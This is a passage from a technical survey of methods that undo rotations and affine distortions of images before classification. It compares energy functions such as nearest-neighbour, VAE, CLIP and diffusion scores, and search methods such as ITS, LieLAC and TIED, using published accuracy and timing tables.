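Instead of asking how large the outputs are, one can measure how close an input is to the training images. The network first processes the training images, and the program stores the features from one of its layers. For each candidate pose x, the energy is the average distance to the k nearest stored features:

E(x) = (1/k) Σ d(φ(x), φ(xᵢ))

Here φ(x) stands for the features of x, and x₁ to x_k are the training images whose features are closest to φ(x). The distance d may be ordinary Euclidean distance, cosine distance (which compares directions and ignores lengths), or a weighted mix of both. A per-class version uses only the stored images of the class that the network predicts for x.

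A nearest-neighbour energy probably avoids some false confidence. A sideways shirt may activate the horizontal-edge detectors strongly enough to produce large logits, but if no training image had that combination of features, the shirt's nearest neighbours are still far away.

A version that needs less memory and computation stores only the average feature of each class, called a prototype, and measures the distance to that. But if half the bicycles in the training data face left and half face right, their prototype may lie between the two groups, where there are no bicycles. Nearest neighbours handle this case better because the stored examples include both groups. The Mahalanobis distance refines the prototype method by accounting for how much the features normally vary in each direction.

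Distance-based energies need access to the network's inner layers and at least a sample of the training images. Most of these images must be in the usual pose, since a stored image of a sideways mug would closely match another sideways mug. The per-class versions also jump suddenly when a small rotation changes the predicted class, for example from "mug" to "bowl", because the program then measures distances to a different set of images.

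### The evidence bound of a variational autoencoder

A generative model trained on the same data as the classifier can approximate -log p(x) more directly. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder q turns an image x into a probability distribution over short codes z, and the decoder reconstructs the image from a code. The training objective is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, called the evidence bound:

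log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x|z) over codes from q(z|x) - KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises codes that are unusual under the model's standard distribution p(z). The energy is minus this bound. A VAE trained on upright digits reconstructs a tilted 4 poorly, so the 4 gets a high energy.

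The energy is only an upper bound on -log p(x), and the gap between them can vary from pose to pose, which can change how the poses are ranked. A more practical difficulty is that the likelihood is close to zero for most poses, so the energy is nearly flat there and gives the search little direction. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* therefore adds a second learned term, trained to be low on real images and high on partly transformed ones. This term is convex in the image, so it has no separate local minima in image space, but it can still have them along an orbit.

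With this energy, a plain convolutional classifier's accuracy rose from 62.9% to 97.2% on affine-transformed digits and fell from 98.5% to 97.9% on ordinary digits. Kim and colleagues also found that the bound worked better than classifier logits in most comparisons that used the same search. These results are for small images of digits, which a simple VAE models well. Varied photographs would need a stronger generative model.

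### CLIP and a diffusion model

Singhal and colleagues take their energy from models that other people have already trained on internet images. Their method, FoCal, combines two terms. The first uses CLIP, which gives an image a similarity score f_c for the name of each class c:

E_CLIP(x) = α · mean(f_c) - β · max(f_c)

The energy is low when an image clearly matches one class. Suppose the upright mug has similarities of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.09 to "mug", "bowl" and "hat". With the usual settings, α = 1 and β = 0.5, its energy is the mean similarity minus half the highest, or 0.17 - 0.15 = 0.02. If the sideways mug has similarities of 0.22, 0.16 and 0.13, the mean is the same but the energy is 0.17 - 0.11 = 0.06.

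The mean also corrects a weakness of the standard logit energy. Adding the same amount to all the scores lowers the standard energy by that amount, but with these settings it raises the CLIP energy by half that amount. An image therefore no longer gets a low energy by vaguely resembling everything.

The second term comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise in a noisy image. To score a candidate x, the program adds known noise ε and measures the error of the model's prediction ε_θ:

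E_diff(x) = average of ‖ε - ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², with x_t = √ā_t · x + √(1 - ā_t) · ε

The number t sets the noise level, and ā_t is the share of the original image's variance that remains at that level. The average is over random noise and several noise levels, and 5 to 10 levels are usually enough. The error should be smaller for images that look like the generator's training data. The full energy is a weighted sum, γ₁E_CLIP + γ₂E_diff.

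The two terms complement each other. Singhal and colleagues measured how often the lowest energy belonged to the correct rotation:

| Energy | Correct rotation (%) | Average error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 68.9 | 37.1 |
| Diffusion only | 82.7 | 22.6 |
| Both | 89.5 | 13.5 |

A likely reason is that CLIP compares the image with named objects, while the diffusion model responds to its general appearance, including the background.

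The diffusion term requires a lot of computation. For eight rotations and five noise levels, Singhal and colleagues estimate the computation at about 56 times that of running the classifier once. This is an upper limit because it includes a final prediction for every candidate, when only one is needed. They used CLIP alone for their ImageNet rotation tests to save computation.

In the same tests, the CLIP energy reduced accuracy on upright images more when the classifier was a different model. With a standard ResNet-50 classifier, it raised accuracy on images rotated by multiples of 45 degrees from 49.0% to 62.4%, but lowered accuracy on upright images from 73.3% to 64.4%. With CLIP itself as the classifier, accuracy on rotated images rose from 67.0% to 73.9%, and accuracy on upright images fell by only 1.9 points. The energy does not depend on the classifier, so both networks presumably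 received much the same poses, which would mean that ResNet-50 loses more accuracy than CLIP when the pose is wrong.

FoCal needs no training but does need some tuning. Singhal and colleagues chose the weights on a small training or validation set. The CLIP term also requires a list of class names.

### An energy trained to predict the classifier's mistakes

The energies described so far estimate whether an image is typical, on the assumption that the classifier does best on typical images. Lindner and colleagues also trained a network to estimate directly whether the classifier will be right.

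Their first idea was to train a network to tell original images from transformed ones. This can produce an energy that is low only in a very narrow range around the original pose, which a search can easily miss. Instead, they ran the classifier on both kinds of image and labelled each image by whether the classifier got it right. If the classifier correctly classifies a mug tilted by 15 degrees, that pose gets a low energy too. This broadens the low-energy region, and a search succeeds if it stops anywhere inside it.

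Training needs labelled images and a decision about which transformations to include, so the method now requires preparation. The network can also learn to detect the blur that rotation causes instead of the pose. To prevent this, Lindner and colleagues applied small transformations, such as a three-degree rotation, to the original images, and randomly blurred or sharpened both the original and the transformed images. Blank corners and other missing areas are harder to disguise. Cutting out the object and placing it on a new background might solve this.

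Lin and Levie's adaptive method uses the classifier's own scores as the energy, and training encourages the classifier to specialise in one orientation per object. A network that has to stay fixed can't be trained this way.

### About twenty scores compared

Lindner and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far, testing about twenty OOD scores as energies on MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), TU Berlin (sketches) and ModelNet10 (3D objects). They used the same type of search, with 60 evaluations per input. None of the scores required further training.

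Distance-based scores did best on all four datasets. The next best were Laplace approximations, which estimate how uncertain the last layer's weights are, and virtual-logit matching, which adds a measure of unusual features to the logit energy. Plain logit scores did worse, as did methods that clip or remove some of the network's activations before computing a logit score.

However, no single distance was best. For each dataset, the table gives the score that did best on validation data and the resulting accuracy on transformed test images. The last column gives the accuracy with the trained energy.

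| Dataset | Best score on validation data | Accuracy (%) | With trained energy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nearest neighbours | 89.8 | 98.1 |
| EMNIST | Nearest neighbours, per class | 56.1 | 75.6 |
| TU Berlin | Prototypes, per class | 28.1 | 31.2 |
| ModelNet10 | Nearest neighbours, per class, mixed distance | 59.6 | 68.2 |

The trained energy did better everywhere, and by almost 20 points on EMNIST. Unlike the other scores, it was trained on the same kinds of transformation as those in the test. Its search also used three to four times as many evaluations, but its network was smaller, so the computation was similar.

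In a plot for one EMNIST character, several scores were high for largely the same poses, but their minima were at quite different poses. Canonicalisation uses only the minimum, so scores that are similar over most of the orbit can still lead to different predictions.

The difference was also large on photographs. For the rotation part of SI-Score, Lindner and colleagues compared 17 equally spaced rotations of each image and tried only two energies to limit computation. The table includes the result of Schmidt and Stober's complete method, which uses the smoothed curvature measure.

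| Method | ViT-B16 (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No canonicalisation | 38.8 | 48.0 |
| Test-time augmentation, 16 rotations | 49.5 | 54.9 |
| Smoothed curvature of logit energy | 49.0 | – |
| Plain logit energy | – | 48.3 |
| Nearest neighbours, per class | – | 60.7 |

Plain logit energy was almost useless for ResNet-50, while nearest neighbours gained 12.7 points with the same candidate rotations and beat averaging by 5.8 points. Logit information can still help on photographs. The curvature measure gained about 10 points with ViT-B16, though it did no better than averaging. It wasn't tested on ResNet-50 here, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from the measure and how much from the different network.

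### Memory and time

Nearest neighbours need the most memory because the program keeps features for every training image. The times in this table are for the whole search, relative to logit energy.

| Score | Memory on MNIST, including the network (MB) | Time on MNIST | Time on ModelNet10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit energy | 18.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prototypes, per class | 18.8 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Nearest neighbours | 229.7 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
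| Nearest neighbours, per class, mixed distance | 229.9 | 1.62 | 1.13 |

Looking up neighbours adds proportionally less time when the network is slower. It adds little for the ModelNet10 network, which takes about 40 times as long per input as the MNIST one. With ResNet-50 on SI-Score, the extra time was below 5%.

A sample of the training data can be enough. For SI-Score, Lindner and colleagues took at most 100 images per class from ImageNet and stored features for about 86,000 of its more than one million images. At 4,096 numbers per image and two bytes per number, these features alone would take up about 0.7 GB.

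### Features that keep the pose

A distance can only detect a wrong pose if the features change with the pose. Many classifiers end with global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. This helps them recognise a mug anywhere in the picture, but it discards the positions of the handle and rim.

Lindner and colleagues kept some spatial information by averaging separately within each cell of a 3 × 3 grid. They then compressed the result to 4,096 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves distances. On SI-Score rotation, this gave 60.7% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for global averaging.

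The depth of the layer may matter as well. Lindner and colleagues tested this by training energies to predict the classifier's mistakes from the original image, the features of a late layer, or only the logits. On EMNIST, accuracy fell as the input came from deeper in the network, which suggests that the network discards pose information along the way. On ModelNet10, an energy trained from scratch on the original data did poorly, but one that started from the classifier's weights and adapted all of them generally beat those based on late features. On TU Berlin, there was no significant difference between an adapted network and late features. They conclude that relying only on deep features is probably not the best choice.

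The more invariant a classifier already is, the less information its late features contain about the pose. Such a classifier needs canonicalisation less, but its features may be of little help in finding the usual pose for the inputs it still gets wrong.

### Why good detectors can be poor energies

OOD scores come from research on detecting unusual inputs. Lindner and colleagues tried tuning a score for detection on EMNIST and then using it as an energy, but none of their three measures of detection quality led to the best settings for canonicalisation. One measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen transformed image scores higher than a randomly chosen original. Another was the share of images that scored lower than their own transformed version.

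A score that is good at detecting wrong poses can still fail in a search, because the search picks the lowest score and a single wrong pose that scores below the upright view is enough to change the result. Suppose a score ranks the upright view below any given wrong pose 95% of the time. A search over 17 rotations compares the upright view with 16 wrong poses, so if the errors were independent, the upright view would have the lowest score only 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 44% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and choosing a pose close to upright does little harm, so the true figure would usually be better.

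Outlier detection also penalises differences that don't affect the choice of pose. A mug with an unusual pattern may have high energy in every pose and be flagged as an outlier, even though its upright view still has the lowest energy in its orbit.

For these reasons, Lindner and colleagues tuned their scores on the accuracy after canonicalisation. This requires labelled validation images with artificial transformations, and it is slow because each setting requires a full search on many images. They first tried 40 settings on each of three small subsets of the validation data, and then ran 15 trials on the full set, starting with the best settings from the subsets. The settings included the layer, the type of pooling and whether to store only the training images that the network classifies correctly.

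### Which energy to try first

If only the logits are available, as with a commercial interface that returns class scores, the log-sum-exp energy is the obvious starting point. The range of sizes and shifts should be narrow, because extreme values produce false confidence. If the network itself is accessible and has dropout layers, it is worth adding smoothing, curvature and about ten dropout runs.

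Per-class nearest neighbours are the best first choice when features and some training images are available, with features from a 3 × 3 grid if the inputs are photographs. Prototypes suit cases where memory is short, or where the owner of the data can share class averages but not individual examples. They add almost no overhead and did best on the sketches.

Someone who has training data but no access to the network's inner layers can still use a separate generative model as the energy. A VAE is a reasonable choice for small, uniform images such as digits. If the data have labels and the likely transformations are known, an energy trained to predict the classifier's mistakes will probably be more accurate, though it requires a training run.

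CLIP can supply the energy when there is no training data, provided that the classes have names and the classifier was trained on ordinary photographs. The diffusion term is worth including when picking the exact rotation matters more than speed.

Any energy can be tested on a few hundred validation images by computing it at every candidate pose and checking whether the classifier is right at the lowest-energy pose. This can save a lot of tuning. If most of the errors occur at one pose, such as 90 degrees, the energy has a false minimum there, and a more thorough search will only find it more often.

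## Searching for the inverse transformation

Finding the lowest energy is trivial for four rotations but not for an affine transformation. With 17 values for each of five parameters, a full grid has 17⁵ points, about 1.4 million, and each one requires a run of the energy network. A practical search can evaluate only a tiny fraction of them.

### The search space

The user first has to decide which kinds of transformation to search, how far each may go, and in what order they combine.

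Rotation repeats after a full turn, but scaling and shearing have no natural limit. Lindner and colleagues searched all rotations, shear factors from -0.5 to 0.5, and scale factors from 1/1.8 to 1.8. Schmidt and Stober limited scaling and shearing to about a quarter in each direction.

If the search range is too narrow, the search can't correct the most distorted inputs. If it is too wide, the search wastes evaluations on poses that never occur, and it may find spurious minima there, such as the specks and blank frames to which some energies assign low values. With several parameters, wider ranges require many more samples to cover. Halving the ranges of two shear and two scale parameters makes the space 16 times smaller, so 60 random samples cover it as densely as 960 covered the original.

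In the MNIST test by Lindner and colleagues, restricting the search range generally improved accuracy. Ranges of shear and scale even smaller than those of the test distortions could improve it further, although they left some digits partly distorted. A little leftover shear probably harms classification less than a false minimum does. Lindner and colleagues recommend tuning the range on validation data like any other setting.

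Order matters because many transformations don't commute, so swapping them changes the result. Suppose someone stretches a square photograph to twice its width and then turns it by 90 degrees, which makes it twice as tall as it is wide. Turning it back and then halving the width restores the square. Halving the width first and then turning it back gives a picture four times as wide as it is tall. In general, inverting a sequence means inverting each step in reverse order.

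Lindner and colleagues usually composed rotation, shearing and scaling in that order, both to distort the test images and to generate the candidates. Strictly, the candidates should have been exact inverses of the distortions, with the steps reversed, but on MNIST exact inverses did worse than the uninverted sequence with smaller shears and scales. The searches still had an advantage because they were designed with rough knowledge of how the images had been distorted, which real users lack.

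### Exhaustive search for C4 and C8

For a small finite group, the program can compute the energies of the whole orbit in one batch: four energies for C4 and eight for C8.

Singhal and colleagues tested this search on SAM, a model that outlines objects, using photographs rotated by random multiples of 90 degrees. SAM's mean average precision, a standard score for masks that runs from 0 to 100, was 62.1 on the rotated photographs, 65.9 after canonicalisation, and 66.3 when the true rotation was supplied. The search picked the right rotation 88.9% of the time, which was enough to recover 3.8 of the possible 4.2 points.

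An exhaustive search always finds the energy's minimum, so a better search could not reduce the remaining errors. With ResNet-50 on rotated ImageNet photographs, FoCal reached 62.4% accuracy. Undoing the known rotation gave 70.8%, and the original upright photographs gave 73.3%. The cropped corners and interpolation therefore account for 2.5 points of the loss, and the other 8.4 points were lost because the energy was lowest at the wrong rotation.

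The same approach works for rotations by any angle if the grid is fine enough. The search becomes harder with a second or third parameter, because each one multiplies the number of candidates.

### One transformation at a time: Inverse Transformation Search

Schmidt and Stober avoid the full grid by correcting one kind of transformation at a time. Their method, Inverse Transformation Search (ITS), is a tree search. With levels for rotation, scaling and shearing, and three surviving candidates per level, it works as follows:

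1. Turn the input to 17 equally spaced angles and score each version with the smoothed curvature measure. An odd number ensures that the unrotated input is one of them.
2. Keep the three best versions, but no more than one for each predicted class.
3. Resize each survivor in 17 ways, score the 51 results, and again keep the three best.
4. Do the same with 17 shears.
5. Return the candidate with the best score.

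This requires evaluating 17 + 51 + 51 = 119 candidates, compared with 17³ = 4,913 for the full grid. The network runs once per dropout sample for each candidate, so ten samples require 1,190 runs.

Keeping only one candidate per class prevents the search from narrowing to a single class too early. A rotated 5 shares many features with a 9, so without this rule all three remaining candidates might be slightly different versions of the image that the network classifies as a 9.

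The method assumes that it can remove each transformation separately. Schmidt and Stober prove that this works if the transformation commutes with everything applied after it. Rotation commutes with uniform scaling, but not with shearing. If shearing follows rotation, no choice at the rotation level removes the rotation cleanly, and the later levels can only correct what remains as well as possible. A second pass might help, so Schmidt and Stober also tested a version with five levels, which repeats rotation and scaling at the end.

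| Dataset | No canonicalisation (%) | ITS, 3 levels (%) | ITS, 5 levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST without the digit 9 | 50.2 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| FashionMNIST | 25.9 | 38.5 | 37.6 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 32.0 | 66.4 | 67.1 |

The gains were large, but the two extra levels made little difference. The results also varied widely across the randomly chosen distortions, with a standard deviation of about 14 points on MNIST. ITS still helped larger networks with rotation, raising accuracy on the rotation part of SI-Score from 42.4% to 54.7% for ConvNeXt and from 25.1% to 34.4% for EfficientNet.

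More computation doesn't reliably improve ITS. Accuracy on rotated and scaled digits peaked when the search kept around three candidates and drew 16 samples per level. Schmidt and Stober suspect this is because the one-per-class rule carries poor candidates to deeper levels, where some reach a high score for the wrong class. They also found that for some combinations of rotation and shear, the second-ranked candidate was right more often than the top-ranked one. They tried to decide when to choose the second by counting how often each class appeared in the tree, but this was only slightly better than relying on the score.

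### Bayesian optimisation in FoCal

Singhal and colleagues use energies that are expensive to compute, so each evaluation has to count. For transformations with continuous parameters, FoCal uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the energy as it goes:

1. Compute the energy at a few starting transformations.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This model predicts the energy at every other transformation and attaches an uncertainty, which grows with the distance from the points already tried.
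3. Choose the transformation with the highest expected improvement, the average amount by which it should beat the best energy so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero.
4. Compute the true energy there, add it to the data and go back to step 2.

Suppose the lowest energy found so far is 0.05. For pose A, the model predicts 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.001, which gives an expected improvement of 0.010. For pose B, it predicts 0.06, worse than the current best, but the standard deviation is 0.05, so B's energy could be far lower. B's expected improvement is 0.015, so the search evaluates B next. Choosing poses by expected improvement balances refining good regions against exploring unknown ones.

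FoCal typically finds a good solution in 50 to 100 evaluations. Singhal and colleagues used 150 iterations for a virtual camera with three coordinates and three angles. They note that 450 random starting points can help exploration but are unnecessary for most scenes.

This search is hard to parallelise because step 3 needs the result of step 4 from the previous round. A graphics processor can score 60 random poses at once, but it has to score the poses in this search largely one after another. The search may be worthwhile if the energy comes from Stable Diffusion and takes a long time to compute. With a small classifier, the waiting and the refitting take up most of the time.

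### Random search with local refinement

Random search has an advantage over a regular grid when there are many parameters. With five parameters, a grid of 60 points includes only two or three values of each, while 60 random points include 60 different values of each. Lindner and colleagues draw their points from a Sobol sequence, which spreads them more evenly than independent random draws.

Random sampling works better when good poses fill more of the search space. If they fill a fraction p of it, N independent samples include at least one good pose with probability 1 - (1 - p)ᴺ. With 60 samples, this probability is 95% for p = 5% but only 45% for p = 1%, where 480 samples raise it to 99%. Even when the samples include a good pose, the search returns a wrong one if that has lower energy.

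Local refinement improves the best samples. The program computes the gradient of the energy with respect to the angle, shear and scale, and takes a few steps in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. In one of Lindner and colleagues' configurations, the search drew 46 samples and refined the best two with three steps each. They count each gradient as two evaluations because it requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the total is 46 + (2 × 3 × 2) = 58 evaluations.

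Refinement requires access to the network's gradients, but plain random search needs only the energy values, so it also works with a model accessible only through a commercial API.

### Gradient descent from many starts: LieLAC

If gradients are available, the search can use them from the beginning. LieLAC, the method in *Lie Algebra Canonicalization*, starts from many random transformations, follows the gradient downhill from each one and keeps the result with the lowest energy. It needs many starts because a single descent stops in the nearest local minimum. For one EMNIST character, Lindner and colleagues fixed three of the five parameters and still found many local minima over the remaining two.

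The "Lie algebra" in the name refers to a way of taking steps without leaving the group. Scale factors have to stay positive, but a gradient step on the factor itself could take it from 0.2 to -0.1, which would flip the image. Multiplying the factor by exp(v) instead keeps it positive for any real number v. The Lie algebra is the space of these numbers v. It is an ordinary flat space even when the group is curved, and the exponential map turns each of its members into a transformation. For affine transformations, v is a small matrix and exp is the matrix exponential.

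Descent can't move between parts of a group that no continuous path connects. For example, no rotation turns a left-handed glove into a right-handed one, so if the inputs may be mirror images, the program needs starting points both with and without a reflection.

### Diffusion over transformations: TIED

Kim and colleagues plotted a classifier's logit energy as a single digit rotated, and the curve was highly rugged. Such ruggedness makes gradients unreliable for finding the right pose, because they are huge at some angles, nearly zero at others, and often point towards the nearest local minimum instead. The group's method, Transformation-Inverting Energy Diffusion (TIED), first smooths the energy surface, then gradually restores the detail.

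TIED treats the unknown transformation as a random quantity. Before seeing the input, it regards all transformations as equally likely. Given the input x, the posterior, meaning the updated distribution over transformations, is

p(g | x) = exp(-E(g⁻¹·x)) · |det J| / Z(x)

The energy E stands for -log p of the training data, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The determinant of J measures how much the inverse transformation expands or compresses volume in input space. Kim and colleagues leave out the determinant in practice because this saves computation and has a negligible effect on performance.

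For the photograph of the mug with energies 2, 7, 9 and 6 at its four rotations, the posterior gives the upright view a probability of 97.5%. The view with energy 6 gets 1.8%, the one with 7 gets 0.7% and the one with 9 gets 0.1%. Rotating the input reorders these probabilities correspondingly, so the posterior is equivariant whatever the energy is. Each canonical form therefore has the same probability for every input in the orbit, although separate draws can give different poses.

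Adding random noise to the angle helps the search because it replaces the posterior's height at each angle with an average over nearby angles. Suppose the posterior has a false spike of height 10 that is 1 degree wide, and a true hill of height 3 that is 40 degrees wide. Averaging over a 20-degree window shrinks the spike to 10 × 1/20 = 0.5 but leaves the top of the hill at 3. It also creates a slope towards the hill at nearby angles where the posterior was flat. As the noise decreases, the window narrows and the search can locate the top precisely.

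The program never computes this average over the whole group. It estimates it from a few samples at each step:

1. Start with a strongly random transformation g, at the highest noise level.
2. Draw a few random perturbations w at the current noise level. Kim and colleagues used two with the classifier energy and four with the autoencoder energy.
3. For each perturbation, compute the energy of the input after undoing g·w⁻¹, a transformation near g.
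4. Compute the gradient of log Σ exp(-E) over these energies (with a small correction for how some groups distort volume). This is a weighted average of the individual gradients. With energies of 2 and 4, the weights are 88% and 12%, so the more plausible pose largely sets the direction.
5. Move g in that direction and add a small random step.
6. Lower the noise level and return to step 2, for 50 rounds in all.
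7. Run the whole procedure 64 times in parallel and keep the result with the lowest energy.

All the movement takes place through the exponential map, so every g along the way is a valid transformation.

TIED's accuracy depends heavily on lowering the noise during the search. On affine-transformed digits with the classifier energy, it reached 82.6% when the noise fell from 1 to 0.1. Accuracy was only 60.0% with the noise fixed at 1, because the search never settles, and 59.8% with it fixed at 0.1, because the search gets stuck near its starting point. Moderate changes to the schedule mattered much less, with accuracy at 79.7% when the noise started at 0.5 and 78.0% when it started at 2.

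### Nine searches with 60 evaluations

Lindner and colleagues compared nine search methods with a budget of 60 evaluations per input. They tuned each method separately and averaged its accuracy over three energies: logit energy, per-class nearest neighbours and the energy trained to predict the classifier's mistakes. Four were versions of coordinate descent, which searches the full range of one parameter at a time and resembles ITS with a single surviving candidate. The weighted version spends more of its evaluations on the first parameter. Simulated annealing takes random steps from several starting points and sometimes accepts a worse pose, but less often as the search goes on.

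| Search | EMNIST, as labelled (%) | MNIST, as labelled (%) | ModelNet10 (%) | TU Berlin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search with refinement | 88.0 | 59.9 | 41.9 | – |
| Random search | 87.0 | 57.4 | 40.3 | 21.1 |
| Multi-start gradient descent | 85.6 | 54.0 | 39.6 | – |
| Simulated annealing | 85.0 | 56.3 | 40.2 | 21.3 |
| ITS | 83.6 | 55.7 | 39.2 | 25.3 |
| Weighted coordinate descent, evenly spaced | 83.0 | 57.0 | 40.2 | 28.7 |
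| Plain coordinate descent | 80.2 | 52.2 | 37.5 | 24.4 |

The headings of the EMNIST and MNIST columns are probably swapped in the published table. EMNIST is the harder dataset, and even an equivariant network reached only 83.9% on transformed EMNIST images in the same paper, so 88.0% for an ordinary classifier with canonicalised inputs is hard to believe. Either way, random search with refinement ranks first and plain random search second.

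Multi-start descent probably performs worse because the budget is small. Sixty evaluations allow 30 gradient computations, which is enough for ten starts with three steps each or three starts with ten steps each.

The exception is the TU Berlin sketches, where ITS and weighted coordinate descent beat random search, and ITS kept its lead at larger budgets. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the fixed order of the parameters happens to guide the search towards poses that the classifier labels correctly. They didn't test gradient methods on the sketches, because gradients take a lot of computation for the recurrent network that processes them. The energies also worked worst on this dataset, so the result may be due more to poor energies than to the sketches themselves.

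The search that reached the lowest energy wasn't the most accurate. Lindner and colleagues scored the energy each method reached from 0 (the lowest found by any method) to 1 (the highest). In the column labelled EMNIST, evenly spaced coordinate descent scored 0.22 and random search scored 0.46, yet random search was four points more accurate. Some of the deepest minima must therefore correspond to the wrong transformation, so finding them doesn't improve accuracy.

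The ranking also depends on the budget. With fewer than about 30 evaluations, coordinate descent could beat random search with refinement. With more, random search with refinement did well on most datasets. Most methods took 0.11 to 0.18 seconds for a batch of 128 MNIST digits, or roughly one millisecond per digit.

### Affine and perspective distortions with a large budget

Kim and colleagues tested TIED against four other methods on 10,000 distorted MNIST digits per transformation group. Every method used the same two energies, the classifier's logit energy and the autoencoder energy from *Lie Algebra Canonicalization*. The perspective group contains the distortions that come from viewing a flat picture at an angle. It has eight parameters, while the affine group has six. Like TIED, Langevin sampling follows gradients and adds noise, but it uses the unsmoothed energy.

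| Method | Affine, classifier energy (%) | Affine, autoencoder energy (%) | Perspective, classifier energy (%) | Perspective, autoencoder energy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No canonicalisation | 55.48 | 55.48 | 87.95 | 87.95 |
| ITS | 67.18 | 45.97 | – | – |
| FoCal's search | 66.97 | 86.38 | 86.45 | 89.69 |
| Langevin sampling | 53.98 | 74.72 | 88.25 | 93.75 |
| LieLAC | 73.79 | 94.38 | 85.93 | 97.39 |
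| TIED | 82.64 | 96.95 | 89.84 | 97.43 |

TIED has the highest accuracy in every column. On affine distortions, it beats LieLAC by 8.9 points with the rugged classifier energy and by 2.6 points with the autoencoder energy. On perspective distortions with the autoencoder energy, its lead is 0.04 points, which is within the error margins. This pattern fits the idea that TIED's advantage comes from smoothing, which helps most where the energy surface is rough.

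Changing the energy had a larger effect than changing the search. LieLAC gained 20.6 points on affine distortions with the autoencoder energy, and clearly beat TIED with the classifier energy. A poor combination of energy and search can also reduce accuracy. With the classifier energy, both LieLAC and FoCal's search did so on perspective distortions, where the classifier was already mostly right. ITS with the autoencoder energy lost almost 10 points on affine distortions, even though Kim and colleagues gave it eight levels instead of the original three to five.

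ITS did much better in Schmidt and Stober's own tests, with 89% on affine-transformed digits. They left out the 9s and used different distortions, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

The table shows the time each method took to process all 10,000 affine-transformed digits on one Nvidia A6000 graphics processor.

| Method | Classifier energy | Autoencoder energy |
|---|---|---|
| ITS | 12 minutes | 13 minutes |
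| LieLAC | 30 minutes | 75 minutes |
| TIED | 37 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Langevin sampling | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |
| FoCal's search | 7 hours | 7 hours |

TIED and LieLAC took almost the same time on perspective distortions, and FoCal's search took 4.5 to 5 hours. TIED's 37 minutes average 0.22 seconds per digit and FoCal's 7 hours average 2.5 seconds, with many digits processed together. TIED would probably take longer than its average on a single digit, because its 50 rounds have to run one after another.

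### What more steps and samples buy

TIED computes 6,400 energy gradients per image with the classifier energy (64 runs × 50 steps × 2 samples) and 12,800 with the autoencoder energy, which uses four samples instead of two. If a gradient counts as two evaluations, TIED with the classifier energy uses 12,800 evaluations per image, more than 200 times the budget of 60 in Lindner and colleagues' comparison.

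Kim and colleagues varied the number of steps and the number of samples, using the classifier energy on affine-transformed digits. The last column is the product of these two numbers and the 64 runs.

| Steps | Samples | Accuracy (%) | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 75.45 | 640 |
| 20 | 1 | 79.62 | 1,280 |
| 50 | 1 | 82.00 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 10 | 78.36 | 6,400 |
| 50 | 2 | 82.63 | 6,400 |
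| 100 | 1 | 82.88 | 6,400 |
| 100 | 10 | 83.78 | 64,000 |

Going from 640 to 6,400 gradients raises accuracy by about 7 points if most of the increase goes into steps. The next tenfold increase adds about 1 point. With 6,400 gradients, using 100 steps and one sample gives accuracy 4.5 points higher than using 10 steps and ten samples. More steps take longer, however, because samples can run in parallel and steps can't. Even the smallest setting was more accurate than LieLAC, which reached 73.79%.

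Nobody has compared TIED with random search and refinement under equal conditions. Lindner and colleagues didn't include TIED or Bayesian optimisation, and Kim and colleagues didn't include random search. Random search with several thousand samples may well close part of the gap, particularly if the energy is smooth.

### Choosing a search by dimensions and budget

The number of parameters usually determines the choice of search method. The table counts a gradient as two evaluations. Rounds are steps that must run one after another, and their number matters most when an application needs a quick answer for a single image.

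| Search | Evaluations per image | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All of C8 | 8 | 1 |
| Random search | 60 | 1 |
| Random search with refinement | 58 | 4 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50–100 | 50–100 |
| ITS, 3 levels, 10 dropout samples | 1,190 | 3, or 30 if the dropout runs are sequential |
| TIED, classifier energy | 12,800 | 50 |

When rotation is the only transformation to undo, an exhaustive search is hard to improve on. The four rotations in C4 (multiples of 90°) are enough for scanned pages and phone photographs that may be sideways or upside down. For arbitrary angles, 17 to 36 candidates are a reasonable start, and a second pass over a few angles around the best one gives more precision with little extra computation.

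For two to six parameters, random search with refinement is the best default with a budget of 30 to a few hundred evaluations. If gradients are unavailable, plain random search scores only a point or two lower. With fewer than 30 evaluations, it makes more sense to search one parameter at a time, starting with rotation and giving it the largest share of the budget. Bayesian optimisation needs many sequential rounds, so it is worthwhile only when a single energy evaluation is slow, as with a diffusion model.

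TIED is the strongest option for full affine or perspective distortions when there is time to compute thousands of gradients per image, for example when processing an archive overnight. Using 20 steps with one sample is worth trying first, since in Kim and colleagues' test this came within about 3 points of the standard setting with a fifth of the computation. If the energy is smooth, LieLAC may do nearly as well with simpler code.

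Before enlarging the search, one can check whether it is causing the errors by running the canonicaliser on upright validation images distorted in known ways. For each image that the network then gets wrong, the energy of the pose found by the search is compared with the energy after undoing the known distortion. If the search's pose has the higher energy, the search missed a better one, and more evaluations should help. If it has the lower energy, the problem is the energy function, so the fix is a better energy function or a narrower search range.

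## Training a small network to estimate the transformation

A search starts over for every input, so the thousandth sideways receipt takes as much computation as the first. If the same kinds of transformation keep occurring, one can instead train a small network to estimate them. Training happens once, and each later input then needs only a quick pass through that network.

### From spatial transformers to equivariant canonicalisers

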